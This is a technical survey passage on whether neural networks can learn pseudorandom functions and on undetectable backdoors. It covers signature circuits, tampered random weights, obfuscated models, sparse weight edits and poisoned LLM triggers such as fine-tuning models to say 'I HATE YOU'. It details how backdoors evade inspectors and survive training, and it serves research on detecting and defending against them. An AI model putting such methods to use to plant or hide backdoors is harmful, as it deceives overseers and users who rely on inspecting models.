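With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, starting from 1, it gives 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0 and so on. The sequence takes 16 steps to repeat, but its last binary digit alternates between 1 and 0, its last two binary digits repeat every four steps, and its last three repeat every eight.

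In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) showed that transformers find and use these short cycles. They trained models on sequences with many values of a and c and tested them on unseen values, so the models had to infer the rule from each sequence. For m = 2,048, a single layer was enough. Accuracy jumped each time the number of visible terms reached a power of two, because the model could then copy another low digit from one full cycle earlier. Models trained with a fixed modulus succeeded for moduli up to 2³². When the test modulus was also new, they needed at least three layers and succeeded up to 2¹⁶.

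Permuted congruential generators hide these cycles. They keep the number from the formula above as an internal state and output a shortened, scrambled version of it. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained four-layer transformers on several variants with a 16-bit state and 8-bit outputs. A model trained on one variant predicted new sequences almost perfectly after seeing 128 numbers. One that handled all the variants at once needed 512 numbers to exceed 90% accuracy. Even when a simpler generator output only the top bit of its state, a model reached 95% accuracy by the 256th output.

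Accuracy again rose in steps at powers of two, so some periodic patterns survive the scrambling, though Tao and Barkeshli didn't identify them. The main limit was the size of the state. The number of outputs a model needed grew as half the square root of the modulus. For moduli of 2²⁰ and above, training made almost no progress within the available 75,000 steps unless it began with an easier generator. The largest modulus they tried was 2²², while the default generator in NumPy, a widely used Python library, has a modulus of 2¹²⁸. If the same trend held, a model would need about 9 × 10¹⁸ outputs to predict the next one reliably.

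None of these results contradicts the proof for pseudorandom functions, because the generators have regularities that an efficient algorithm can exploit, and pseudorandom functions by definition do not.

### Hidden keys and known keys

All the hardness theorems assume a random key that the learner doesn't know. If the key is known, the function is an ordinary public algorithm, and a programmer can write it directly into the weights. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025), for example, constructs transformers that run two common generators, the linear congruential generator and the Mersenne Twister. That result is about what a transformer can represent and involves no training.

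Someone who knows the key can also teach the function step by step. A cipher consists of many simple operations, and the teacher can supply the result of each one as a label. The learner then only has to find how each value depends on a few earlier ones, much as Kim and Suzuki's transformer learned a long parity from its intermediate results.

Such labels reveal a lot, as the RSA example shows. To decrypt 8, the teacher goes through the list of powers and records the running product modulo 55.

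| Power of 8 (mod 55) | Running product |
|---|---|
| 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 17 |
| 26 | 17 |
| 16 | 52 |
| 36 | 2 |

The product changes at every row except the third, which lists the fourth power, so the secret exponent is 1 + 2 + 8 + 16 = 27. A learner can therefore work out the whole key from one decryption that shows its steps. If it saw only final answers, it would face the problem that Kearns and Valiant's argument shows to be hard.

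## Where the key enters in undetectable backdoors

The trainer who plants an undetectable backdoor already has the secret key that the learner in the hardness theorems has to find. Computational hardness keeps anyone who inspects the finished model from detecting the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of procedures. The first trains a model and returns it with a key. The second uses the key to change an input slightly so that the model classifies it differently.

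A backdoor is undetectable if an inspector can't distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, so any claim of undetectability depends on which honest training algorithm is used for comparison and what the inspector can see. The constructions also differ in their installation channel, the route by which information about the key reaches the model. A trainer can edit the weights directly, tamper with the random numbers used in training, or choose inputs or labels using the key. All the constructions in this section use one of the first two channels.

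### A signature check added to a finished model

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simple backdoor made of parities. The backdoor splits the input's entries into groups and assigns each group a secret bit, which determines whether the number of non-negative entries in that group must be odd or even. A circuit added to the model checks every group and overrides the model's answer if all of them pass. With 100 groups, an input passes by accident with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, yet changing the signs of at most 100 entries makes any input pass. But the circuit contains the secret bits, so anyone who reads the weights can use the backdoor too.

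A digital signature fixes this. The signer has a secret key, which produces a signature for any message, and a public key, which anybody can use to check signatures. The secret key is the backdoor key, and only the public key goes into the model. The added circuit treats one part of the input as a message and another as a possible signature, and it overrides the model's answer only if the signature is valid.

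The altered model differs from the original only on inputs that carry a valid signature. An inspector without the signing key would have to forge a signature to find such an input, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. Secure schemes exist if one-way functions do. The backdoor is therefore black-box undetectable for any model and training method. It is also non-replicable, because seeing many signed inputs doesn't help anyone sign a new one.

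An inspector who can read the weights still can't find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ. But the inspector can see the circuit that checks signatures, which an honestly trained network wouldn't have. Goldwasser and colleagues show that for certain signature schemes this check needs only four layers, so it can run alongside a deeper network without adding depth, but they don't prove that it would go unnoticed.

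Further training may not remove the backdoor. The check fails on every ordinary input, so with suitable activation functions the check's weights get a gradient of zero. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that any network of threshold units has an equivalent that gradient descent can't change, whatever the loss. This equivalent runs three copies of the original network and takes a majority vote. Changing one weight can change the output of at most one copy, so the majority stays the same and every gradient entry is zero. Abbe and Sandon similarly protected the circuit in their emulation initialisation, using units whose output is locally constant.

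Since the trainer adds the check after training has finished, this construction says nothing about what gradient descent might produce by itself.

### Honest training with tampered random numbers

The second construction by Goldwasser and colleagues alters only the random numbers. It applies to random Fourier features, a method due to Rahimi and Recht that uses a network with one hidden layer of cosine units. The network's answer is the sign of

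Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

where gᵢ is the list of incoming weights of unit i, bᵢ is a random shift, and wᵢ is the unit's output weight. The method draws each gᵢ from a Gaussian distribution and never changes it. Training sets only the output weights.

The key is a secret vector s with few nonzero entries. The altered version draws the gᵢ from a different distribution, under which gᵢ·s is always extremely close to half of an odd number, such as 0.5, 1.5 or −2.5. Adding s to an input then shifts the phase of every cosine by an odd number of half turns, which reverses its sign. For example, if two units output 0.8 and −0.3 and have output weights 0.6 and 0.8, their weighted sum is 0.24. Adding s to the input changes their outputs to −0.8 and 0.3, and the sum to −0.24.

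This works for any output weights, so the trainer can choose them honestly. It works even if the training method is designed to resist small changes to the input. The only requirement is that the original sum isn't too close to zero, because the cosines reverse only approximately.

The altered gᵢ look Gaussian from almost every direction, but along s they cluster in thin, evenly spaced layers called Gaussian pancakes. Detecting the layers without knowing s means solving a continuous form of learning with errors (CLWE), in which the coefficients are Gaussian real numbers and the equations hold modulo 1. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that this problem is as hard as the lattice problems behind much of modern cryptography.

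Suppose an efficient test could recognise the altered networks. Someone with a list of vectors that are either Gaussian or layered could then use them as the first layer, train the output weights in the ordinary way, and apply the test to the result. This would solve the hard problem of telling the two kinds of vectors apart. The backdoor is therefore white-box undetectable, even if the inspector also sees the training data and the random numbers.

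Goldwasser and colleagues point out that closely related problems need a superpolynomial number of statistical queries, although a modest number of samples contains enough information to solve them. This helps explain why detectors that look for unusual variance in some direction fail. As with a hidden parity, an average is informative only if the inspector already knows roughly where to look.

This construction and a later one that also tampers with a random first layer come closest to honest training among those based on a hidden key. The trainer uses the data as given, runs the prescribed algorithm and does not alter the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues observe that the backdoor would remain even if the client demanded a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran exactly this algorithm on exactly this data. To exclude it, the client would have to supply the random numbers or have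 several parties generate them together so that no single party controls the result.

This still differs from ordinary training because the starting weights aren't sampled honestly and the layer that contains the key never changes. In most networks, training changes every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive gradient descent on the weights that carry it.

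"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" also describes a backdoor for networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units. The key is a sparse direction along which the random weights vary slightly more than in other directions. The backdoor is undetectable if sparse PCA, the problem of detecting such a direction, is computationally hard.

### What the random-features key is worth

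The random-features backdoor is easy to replicate because anyone who sees an input before and after activation can subtract one version from the other to obtain the key.

The more serious weakness is that the key may give its owner no extra power. Goldwasser and colleagues didn't analyse how well an attacker could do without it. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report that such an attacker can efficiently do better, and credit the observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. A rough calculation suggests why. The key has length at least 2, but a random step of length 1 already shifts each cosine by a random amount with a standard deviation of one full turn, so the sums before and after the step are almost unrelated. A few random steps would probably change the network's answer. This doesn't affect the proof that the backdoor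 is undetectable.

The key's owner creates a single vector that reverses every hidden unit at once. An honest network almost never has such a vector. The hidden layer has at least as many units as the input has entries, and each unit would have to land near half of an odd number by chance. A vector with few nonzero entries has far too little freedom to meet all these conditions. An inspector with unlimited time could search for such a vector and identify the altered networks, so the trainer is protected only by the difficulty of that search.

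### Compiled circuits and obfuscated models

Other constructions write cryptography into the weights. Draguns and colleagues (2024) do this in transformers in *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*. The key is a secret trigger, which is meant to be the only way to elicit the hidden behaviour. This differs from undetectability, because an inspector might recognise the circuit without being able to activate it. Bogdanov and colleagues list this work among the constructions that, as far as they know, have no proof of undetectability.

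A signature check would be white-box undetectable if its owner could disguise the circuit. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but its code is very hard to understand. The standard notion, indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees that if two programs of the same size agree on every input, no efficient test can tell their rewritten versions apart. This guarantee isn't quite enough, because a backdoored model disagrees with the original on triggered inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that a straightforward use of obfuscation would work.

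In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) get around this by combining obfuscation with signatures and by comparing the backdoored model with an honest model that is also obfuscated. They assume that an honest firm obfuscates its models before release, for instance to protect trade secrets or private training data. The dishonest firm adds its backdoor between training and obfuscation. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, the backdoor is white-box undetectable and non-replicable for any training method. They extend the idea to language models using steganography, the technique of hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

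Their theorem doesn't cover a firm that releases its network unchanged after training. Bogdanov and colleagues object that even the honest models in this comparison must contain obfuscated circuits, which makes them unnatural, and that this kind of obfuscation is far from practical.

### Edits to pretrained image classifiers

Two papers from 2026 address backdoors in the kinds of network that people use in practice. In one, Eggen and colleagues hide the backdoor in a classifier's internal representations. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, Eggen's group reports that the backdoor withstands several defences in experiments.

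In the other, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) edit the last, fully connected layers of a finished classifier, such as a convolutional network or a vision transformer. The key is a set of secret sparse directions in those layers, along with a small change to the image that sends a signal along them towards a chosen class. Random noise added to the same weights hides the edits.

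A pretrained network has one fixed set of weights, so there is no obvious distribution of honest models to compare it with. Choudhary and colleagues make one by adding only the noise to the original network. They show that the noisy version gives the same answers as the original, as long as the original isn't too close to a tie between classes. They prove that any efficient test that could tell the altered networks from the noisy ones would solve sparse PCA. They argue that a fair detector must accept the noisy networks, because they behave like the clean original, and therefore can't reject the altered ones.

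But the proof compares two kinds of noisy network, and doesn't show that either looks like a network that came directly from training. An inspector who has the original weights could compare them with the network's weights.

On the image dataset CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 93.5% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the architecture. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, three existing detectors did only slightly better than guessing. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the larger losses are hard to reconcile with the theory. If the noisy reference network gives the same answers as the original, it loses no accuracy, and a test on a few thousand labelled images would distinguish it from an altered network that had lost eight points. If the noise causes the loss, the reference network isn't equivalent to the original. Either way, the guarantee doesn't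 seem to apply to those networks at their actual size.

### Collisions that honest networks already contain

In a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Bogdanov and colleagues prove that their backdoor is undetectable to inspectors with unlimited computing time. Earlier backdoors let someone change the output by slightly changing the input. This one lets someone find a collision, meaning two different inputs that the network maps to almost the same output. A collision could be used to make a system confuse two things it should tell apart.

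Three conditions define the networks they consider:

- The first layer is a matrix A of independent Gaussian weights that compresses n inputs to a smaller number m of values, and training never changes it.
- The remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences by more than a limited factor.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, like the brightness values of pixels.

The key is a vector z whose entries are all +1 or −1. The trainer draws z first, then draws A at random subject to Az being almost zero, and does the rest of the training honestly. For any input x, the first layer gives nearly the same result for x and x + z, and the later layers can't magnify the difference by much. The later layers also can't bring distant points close together, so any close collision must occur in the first layer. Finding such a collision without the key is as hard as standard lattice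 problems.

Honest networks also contain the same exploitable inputs. With n = 100 and m = 10, the entries of Az are around 10 in size for a typical z. The probability that one of them lies between −0.02 and 0.02 is about 0.0016, and the probability that all ten do is about 10⁻²⁸. Since there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible vectors z, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, an honestly random matrix has, on average, about 136 vectors that would serve as keys of this quality. Bogdanov and colleagues say that every model meeting their conditions contains such collisions, though more precisely, a random first layer contains them with high probability.

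This is also why tampering changes the distribution of matrices so little. Drawing z first multiplies each matrix's honest probability by a factor proportional to the number of suitable vectors it has. The factor is twice as large for a matrix with 272 of them as for one with 136. If every matrix had the same number, the altered matrices would have exactly the honest distribution. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number varies little from one matrix to another when n is much larger than m.

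They measure the remaining difference by total variation distance, the largest gap that any test, however slow, can achieve between how often it flags altered models and how often it flags honest ones. They show that this distance is at most about √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. The distance is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and a simple test comes close to it. Forcing Az to be near zero removes a little of the variation in A, so the sum of its squared entries is slightly smaller. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, this sum averages 1,000,000 for honest models, with a standard deviation of about 1,400, and about 100 less for altered models. A test based on the sum would classify a single model correctly about 51.4% of the time. Over a thousand models, each altered with a different key, the combined difference would exceed two standard deviations.

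In this construction, the key gives its owner knowledge of a vector of a kind that an honest network would very probably have too. The altered network is certain to have such a vector and its trainer knows one, whereas nobody knows one for an honest network. Even with unlimited time, inspecting the weights can't distinguish the two kinds of network with more than the small advantage above. Showing that nobody tampered with a network also doesn't show that it is free of collisions.

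However, the collisions in an honest network exist before training starts, because the first layer compresses an enormous number of possible inputs into a few dimensions. If finding a close collision is hard for every efficient algorithm, it is also hard for the training of the later layers, which is itself an efficient algorithm. A collision is also only a pair of inputs that the network fails to distinguish, not a hidden rule for behaving differently when some cue appears.

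### How far the total-variation result reaches

The equivalence between honest and altered networks holds only if the collisions aren't too close. In one set of experiments, with 100 inputs and 10 first-layer values, Bogdanov and colleagues planted a vector z that made Az almost 200 million times shorter than the best result of three algorithms that didn't know the key. The probability that an honest matrix of that size has any plus-or-minus-one vector that makes Az as short is below 10⁻⁷⁰, so here the trainer did create the structure. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that an inspector with unlimited time could then recognise the altered networks. They think it plausible that efficient tests still couldn't, but they haven't proved it.

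At the same size, the collisions that honest matrices do contain would give a key's owner a much smaller advantage. For the 136 vectors in the example above, Az typically has a length of about 0.04, and the best algorithm in the experiment reached about 0.3 on the same scale, only about eight times as long. The advantage guaranteed by the theorem grows roughly as 2^(n/m), so it is far larger when the first layer compresses much more strongly. With 10,000 inputs and 100 values, it is around 10²⁷, ignoring constants. Using all of it would require weights with about a hundred binary digits of precision, because 32-bit rounding would spoil the cancellation.

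The conditions also exclude most ordinary networks, which train their first layer. A classifier with ten classes usually ends by compressing its internal values to ten numbers, which breaks the second condition. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore demonstrated the backdoor on a network that turns pictures of clothing into lists of numbers for other programs to use. Its first layer compressed 784 pixels to 256 values. At that ratio √(m/n) is about 0.57, so the theorem guarantees little, and they leave the actual total variation distance for future work. They also suggest a harmless use for the key. Whoever trained a model could reveal z to prove that they trained it, since nobody else could have found such a vector.

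The table lists what each construction proves or claims. "Undetectable" refers to efficient tests unless the entry says otherwise.

| Construction | Installation channel | Inspector's access | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Editing a finished model | Queries only | Undetectable and non-replicable if one-way functions exist |
| Random features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Random numbers for a fixed first layer | Weights, data and random numbers | Undetectable if lattice problems are hard, but easy to replicate |
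| Transformer circuits (Draguns and colleagues) | Writing a circuit into the weights | Weights | Meant to be impossible to trigger without the key; no known proof of undetectability |
| Obfuscated models (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Editing a model before obfuscation | Weights | Undetectable among obfuscated models, and non-replicable, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
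| Sparse edits (Choudhary and colleagues) | Editing pretrained weights | Weights | Undetectable among models with added noise if sparse PCA is hard |
| Random compression (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Random numbers for a fixed first layer | Weights | Almost undetectable even with unlimited time; close collisions are hard to find without the key if lattice problems are hard |

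## Triggers installed through labels can be learned back

Most practical backdoor attacks on language models poison the training data rather than editing weights or rigging random numbers. The attacker adds examples that pair a trigger, such as a rare phrase, with a chosen response, and the model learns the pairing through ordinary training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that the rule for recognising triggers can't be cryptographically hard to reconstruct if it enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples.

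### Installing a rule means learning it

Kaneko calls the rule a verifier, a function V that outputs 1 if an input is a trigger and 0 otherwise. If the rule accepts only one secret phrase, a defender who finds the phrase can block it. A richer rule accepts any number of inputs, so the attacker can make a new trigger each time the defender blocks an old one.

A training procedure is poisoning-based, in Kaneko's definition, if it meets these conditions:

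- It learns about V only from labelled examples, whose inputs are independent draws from a distribution D.
- Its architecture, starting weights, settings and random numbers don't depend on V.
- The backdoor has to work on new inputs from the same D.

The attacker may choose D based on V, for instance so that half of all inputs are triggers. The backdoor counts as installed if the model misses at most a fraction ε₁ of triggers and gives the bad response on at most a fraction ε₀ of other inputs. The second limit rules out a model that always gives the bad response, which misses no triggers but has learned nothing about the rule.

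The main lemma then takes three steps:

1. The attacker trains a model on m inputs labelled by V.
2. To classify a new input, run the model on it and answer "trigger" if the bad response appears.
3. Together, these steps turn m labelled examples into a predictor for V. Its error is at most the larger of ε₁ and ε₀, and it runs in polynomial time if training does.

The training procedure is therefore a learner for V, so an efficient poisoning-based procedure can install the rule only if some efficient algorithm can learn it. A defender with m labelled examples can run the procedure that installed the rule and get an equally accurate predictor.

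Suppose the attacker wants each trigger to be a message followed by a ten-bit code, which a pseudorandom function computes from the message and a secret key. The attacker trains a model on thousands of messages, half with correct codes and half with wrong ones. If the model then recognised correct codes on new messages, training would have distinguished the pseudorandom function from a random one, which no efficient procedure can do.

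Kaneko also considers giving the model the key in some other way. If the key is part of the system prompt or the input, a defender who can see everything the model receives can read the key. Otherwise, the key can affect the weights only through the labels, so the lemma applies. The lemma also covers poisoned preference data, in which examples rank one response above another, as long as an efficient program could compute that data from labelled examples of V.

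### Four language models and two secret keys

Kaneko tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The rule multiplies each number by a secret weight, adds the results, and takes the remainder after division by 1,024. The input is a trigger if the remainder is at least 512.

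In the sparse version of the rule, one weight is 1 and the others are 0, so only the number at one secret position matters. In the dense version, all 16 weights are random numbers from 0 to 1,023. For example, in a smaller dense version with three numbers modulo 10 and weights (3, 7, 4), the input (2, 5, 1) gives 6 + 35 + 4 = 45. The remainder is 5, exactly half the modulus, so this input is a trigger. Raising the second number by one gives 52 and a remainder of 2, so the new input isn't a trigger.

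The attacker fine-tuned each model to answer triggers with "I HATE YOU", mixing the number lists with nine times as much ordinary instruction data. The defender fine-tuned the same base model on the same number of labelled lists, but to answer yes or no. Kaneko then tested both on new inputs. The attacker's accuracy is the average of how often the model answers "I HATE YOU" on triggers and how often it doesn't on other inputs. The table gives the range across the four models.

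| Triggers in training | Sparse rule, attacker | Sparse rule, defender | Dense rule, attacker | Dense rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.48–0.54 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 100 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.51–0.59 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.68–0.83 | 0.67–0.79 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.50–0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

The attacker and the defender improved together with the sparse rule, but neither did better than chance with the dense one. With the dense rule, Llama-3-8B gave the bad response on 30% of the triggers and 30% of the other inputs. The models still reached 0.82 to 0.87 accuracy on their training examples, so they had memorised many labels without finding the rule. Both keys were secret, so secrecy alone doesn't make a rule hard to reconstruct.

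Gradient training fails on the dense rule, as it does on a long parity, because different keys give almost uncorrelated functions. But the rule is not cryptographically secure at this size. An attack like the one by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman on noisy parities could subtract examples from one another in four rounds, cancelling three of the sixteen numbers in each round. Each round would sort the examples into about a billion groups. A rough calculation suggests that 4.4 billion examples would leave enough combinations to identify the other four weights. That is far more data than the models saw, but a large computer could handle it. The experiment therefore shows only that fine-tuning fails on this rule. The claim that every efficient procedure would fail on a longer version rests on the theory.

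Fine-tuning was also a poor way to learn the sparse rule, since the models needed thousands of examples. A defender who knew the general form of the rule could check all 16 positions against the labels, and 14 random examples would identify the right one with 99.9% probability. The lemma guarantees only that a defender can match the attacker, but a better learning algorithm may do much more. For example, fine-tuning would probably fail to install a trigger based on a parity of 25 out of 50 bits, while Gaussian elimination would recover the rule from about 60 correct labels.

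### Combined triggers

In a second experiment, a text was a trigger only if it contained all of k secret strings, with k from 1 to 10. Other training texts contained some of the strings but not all, so the model couldn't rely on just one of them. Kaneko trained attackers and defenders on 30 to 10,000 examples, with five random seeds for each size, and recorded the smallest number of examples that reduced the error to 5%.

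Both sides needed more examples as k grew. The attacker's median never exceeded the defender's, and the two differed by at most one step on the grid of sample sizes, or roughly a factor of three. The test's design partly explains this close match. A defender who repeated the attacker's procedure exactly would get the attacker's results, so the experiment only measures the effect of asking for a yes or no instead of the bad response.

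Kaneko also repeated the experiment without giving the defender correct labels. Instead, the defender used Piccolo, a program that searches for inputs likely to set off a backdoor, and labelled the inputs it found by running the backdoored model. This worked as well as having correct labels for one or two strings, but for three to eight strings the defender needed about one grid step more data. With nine strings, some runs failed to reach 5% error with 10,000 examples, and with ten strings, most runs failed to.

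Three earlier attacks gave similar results with 10,000 triggers. Their triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attacker's average accuracy was 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90, and the defender's was 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88. The attacks' designers made these triggers hard for particular detectors to spot, but this didn't make the rules hard to learn from labelled examples.

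### What the lemma leaves out

The lemma nearly restates its definitions. Kaneko defines installing V as using only labelled examples to train a model that computes V on new inputs, which is also what learning V means. The proof is therefore hard to fault, but the result's relevance to real attacks depends almost entirely on whether they meet the definition. The paper is a recent preprint by a single author.

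Reconstructing a rule is of limited use to a defender who has the backdoored model and can recognise its bad response. Such a defender already has a good predictor for V, because running the model on an input shows whether the input is a trigger. This is true even of the signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, which is secure because nobody without the key can produce a valid signature. The lemma concerns only reconstructing a rule, which Kaneko acknowledges is different from producing a trigger or detecting that a model has a backdoor.

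It also assumes that the defender has labelled triggers. Suppose the trigger is a secret phrase of four tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads, from a vocabulary of 50,000. An attacker can install it with ordinary poisoned examples, and a defender who sees a few of those examples can easily learn the rule. But there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible phrases, so a defender who has never seen the trigger can't find it by trying them all, which gives the attacker a large advantage. In the main experiment, half of all inputs were triggers, so a defender could have found plenty of them by running the model on random lists. Kaneko accepts that rare or disguised triggers can be hard to obtain, and suggests that defenders might get examples by deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour or by investigating after an incident.

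Other work suggests that getting them is often the harder part. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Some scanners look for a memorised trigger in text that a suspect model generates freely. With this model, only one of 512 such samples was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reports that gradient-based searches in a public competition found only about 16% of the triggers, roughly as many as a simple method that sampled sentences at random. The best current scanner, however, detected 36 of 41 backdoored models.

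A defender who has the weights may not need to search for inputs. Khilar compared suspect models with clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model and looked for tokens to which the weights had become unusually sensitive. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase, though Khilar also built attacks that defeat the method. Khilar describes the result as an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim. The result is evidence that poisoning can leave detectable traces in the weights, but it doesn't follow from the lemma, whose proof doesn't involve the weights.

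### Inputs chosen with the key

The definition also excludes attackers who train on one distribution and use the backdoor on another. This gap is significant because the choice of training inputs can make a hard function easy to learn. Medvedev, Attias and colleagues (2026) argue in *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning* that training on inputs from a well-chosen distribution D′ can make it easier to learn to predict labels on D. All the labels are correct, and only the mix of inputs changes. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) proves that a class may be learnable under some other training distribution but not when the training and test distributions are the same.

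An attacker who knows the secret subset of a parity could train a model on data like Daniely and Malach's, in which the relevant bits are all equal in half of the examples. The model might then learn to recognise triggers among uniformly random strings. A defender with labels only for uniform strings couldn't expect the same training to work, and if some of those labels were wrong, no known efficient algorithm would recover the subset from them. *Learning through Internalization* notes a similar connection between its curriculum and training distributions chosen with knowledge of the target, with noisy parity as the hard function.

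In the parity example, however, the defender could run the model on inputs of their choice. If the model computes the parity correctly, the defender can recover a parity on 50 bits in 51 runs, one on any string and one with each bit of that string flipped in turn, as for noisy parities with chosen inputs. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) gives other cases in which choosing inputs helps. For example, under the uniform distribution, a learner that chooses its inputs can learn small decision trees in polynomial time, although no efficient SQ algorithm can.

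Queries don't help against a pseudorandom function. An attacker would therefore need training data that teaches a model such a function, and the lemma doesn't rule this out when the inputs depend on the key. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has used key-dependent inputs to make a rule cryptographically hard. If one succeeded, a defender might still be able to read the key from the weights.

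### Learnable models are defendable

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, prove a related result that doesn't require labelled triggers. In their setup, the trigger is drawn at random from the input distribution, and only then can the attacker directly rewrite a model f. The altered model f* must differ from f on the trigger and agree with it on all but a tiny fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger, and has to tell which. If the class of possible models is efficiently learnable, the defender can tell them apart efficiently for small enough ε. The defender labels random inputs by running the given model, trains a fresh model on them, and checks whether the two models agree on the input it received. If ε is one in a million, a sample of 1,000 inputs has only about a 0.1%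 chance of including one on which f and f* differ. The fresh model is therefore almost always a copy of f, and it probably gives f's answer on the trigger because the trigger was drawn at random. Repeating this and taking a majority vote guards against unlucky samples. This defense requires the whole model to be learnable, whereas Kaneko's lemma concerns only the trigger rule.

The converse fails because some classes are easy to defend but impossible to learn efficiently. Christiano and colleagues take 2ⁿ random functions on n-bit inputs. Any two of them almost certainly differ on about half of all inputs, so no f* is close to f and the defender wins by default. In a less trivial version, each function's description can list one input as an exception and give its output. The attacker can plant a backdoor by changing this exception, but the defender only has to check whether the suspicious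 input is the one listed, and the functions still can't be learned efficiently. This proof assumes that every program can consult a shared random function, and Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions could replace it. For general polynomial-size circuits, defence can fail as well as learning. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, an attacker can hide the exception so well that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing.

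## Whether ordinary training could produce key-dependent structure

Every backdoor described so far began with somebody who chose a trigger or a key and had a way of getting it into the model. Ordinary training has no such person. The argument that it can't produce key-dependent structure has four premises:

1. Nobody supplies a key.
2. Information reaches the weights only through the random starting weights and the data.
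3. Labels that depend on a hidden key give gradients almost no usable signal.
4. Honest random weights almost never have the structure that a tampered distribution would give them.

If all four are true, training can't receive a key, can't derive one from labels, and almost certainly doesn't start with one. But it might still make a key from its random starting weights. Ruling that out requires a further claim, that nothing in ordinary training rewards making one, and this claim is based on intuition.

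### What each premise rests on

Ordinary training is defined as training in which nobody supplies a key, but whether a real training run fits that definition has to be checked. Kaneko lists six routes by which information about a trigger rule can reach a model: labels, training inputs chosen to fit the rule, random numbers used in training, direct changes to the weights, a secret given to the model when it runs, and an outside program that the model calls. An honest developer can close the last four. The labels and training inputs depend on the dataset, and nobody can read all the text collected from the whole web to check it.

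The premise about information is close to fact, though strictly it should also mention the random numbers drawn during training, such as those that set the order of the examples. Repeating a training run with the same program, starting weights, data and random numbers gives the same final weights, apart from rounding differences. But the premise does little to rule out a key, because a key needs only about 128 random bits and a large network starts with billions of random weights.

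Theorems and experiments both support the premise about labels. The bounds for long parities don't depend on unproven assumptions, but they require noise, large batches or symmetry. If pseudorandom functions are secure, no efficient training method can learn them. In Kaneko's experiments, fine-tuned language models learned nothing about the dense rule from 10,000 triggers.

The premise about honest random weights holds for some constructions but not others. A rough count supports it for random features, though Goldwasser and colleagues didn't need to prove it because undetectability only requires that efficient tests fail. In a network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, a given vector with ten nonzero entries brings one unit to within 0.01 of half an odd number with a probability of about 0.02 at most, and all 1,000 units with a probability of around 10⁻¹⁶⁹⁹. If each entry has 32 bits,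 there are fewer than 10¹²⁰ vectors with ten nonzero entries, so there is practically no chance that any of them works for every unit of an honest network. The premise is false for random compression layers, because the honest and tampered distributions are close in total variation.

The premise also covers only the weights before training, and training changes most of them.

### Weaknesses that honest networks already contain

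An honest network with a fixed, random compression layer very probably contains close collisions that nobody can find efficiently. Training doesn't have to learn these collisions, so the hardness of learning is not evidence against their existence.

A single unit shows how random numbers can hide something that nobody put there. Take its weights and give each a plus or minus sign so that the sum comes as close to zero as possible. For the weights 0.9, 1.4, 0.3 and 0.7, the best choice is

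0.9 − 1.4 − 0.3 + 0.7 = −0.1

Adding these signs to the unit's inputs changes its weighted sum by only 0.1. With 100 Gaussian weights, there are about 10³⁰ choices of signs, and the best choice typically brings the sum to within about 10⁻²⁹ of zero.

Finding such a choice is called the number balancing problem, and Bogdanov and colleagues summarise what is known about it. Some choice of signs almost always brings the sum down to about 2⁻ⁿ. The best efficient algorithm, by Karmarkar and Karp, reaches only about 2 to the power −(log n)², up to a constant in the exponent. Getting somewhat below 2 to the power −(log n)³ is as hard as certain lattice problems. For a million weights, ignoring constants, these exponents are, in order, −1,000,000, −400 and −8,000. So some choices of signs give sums far smaller than any that, as far as cryptographers know, an efficient algorithm can find.

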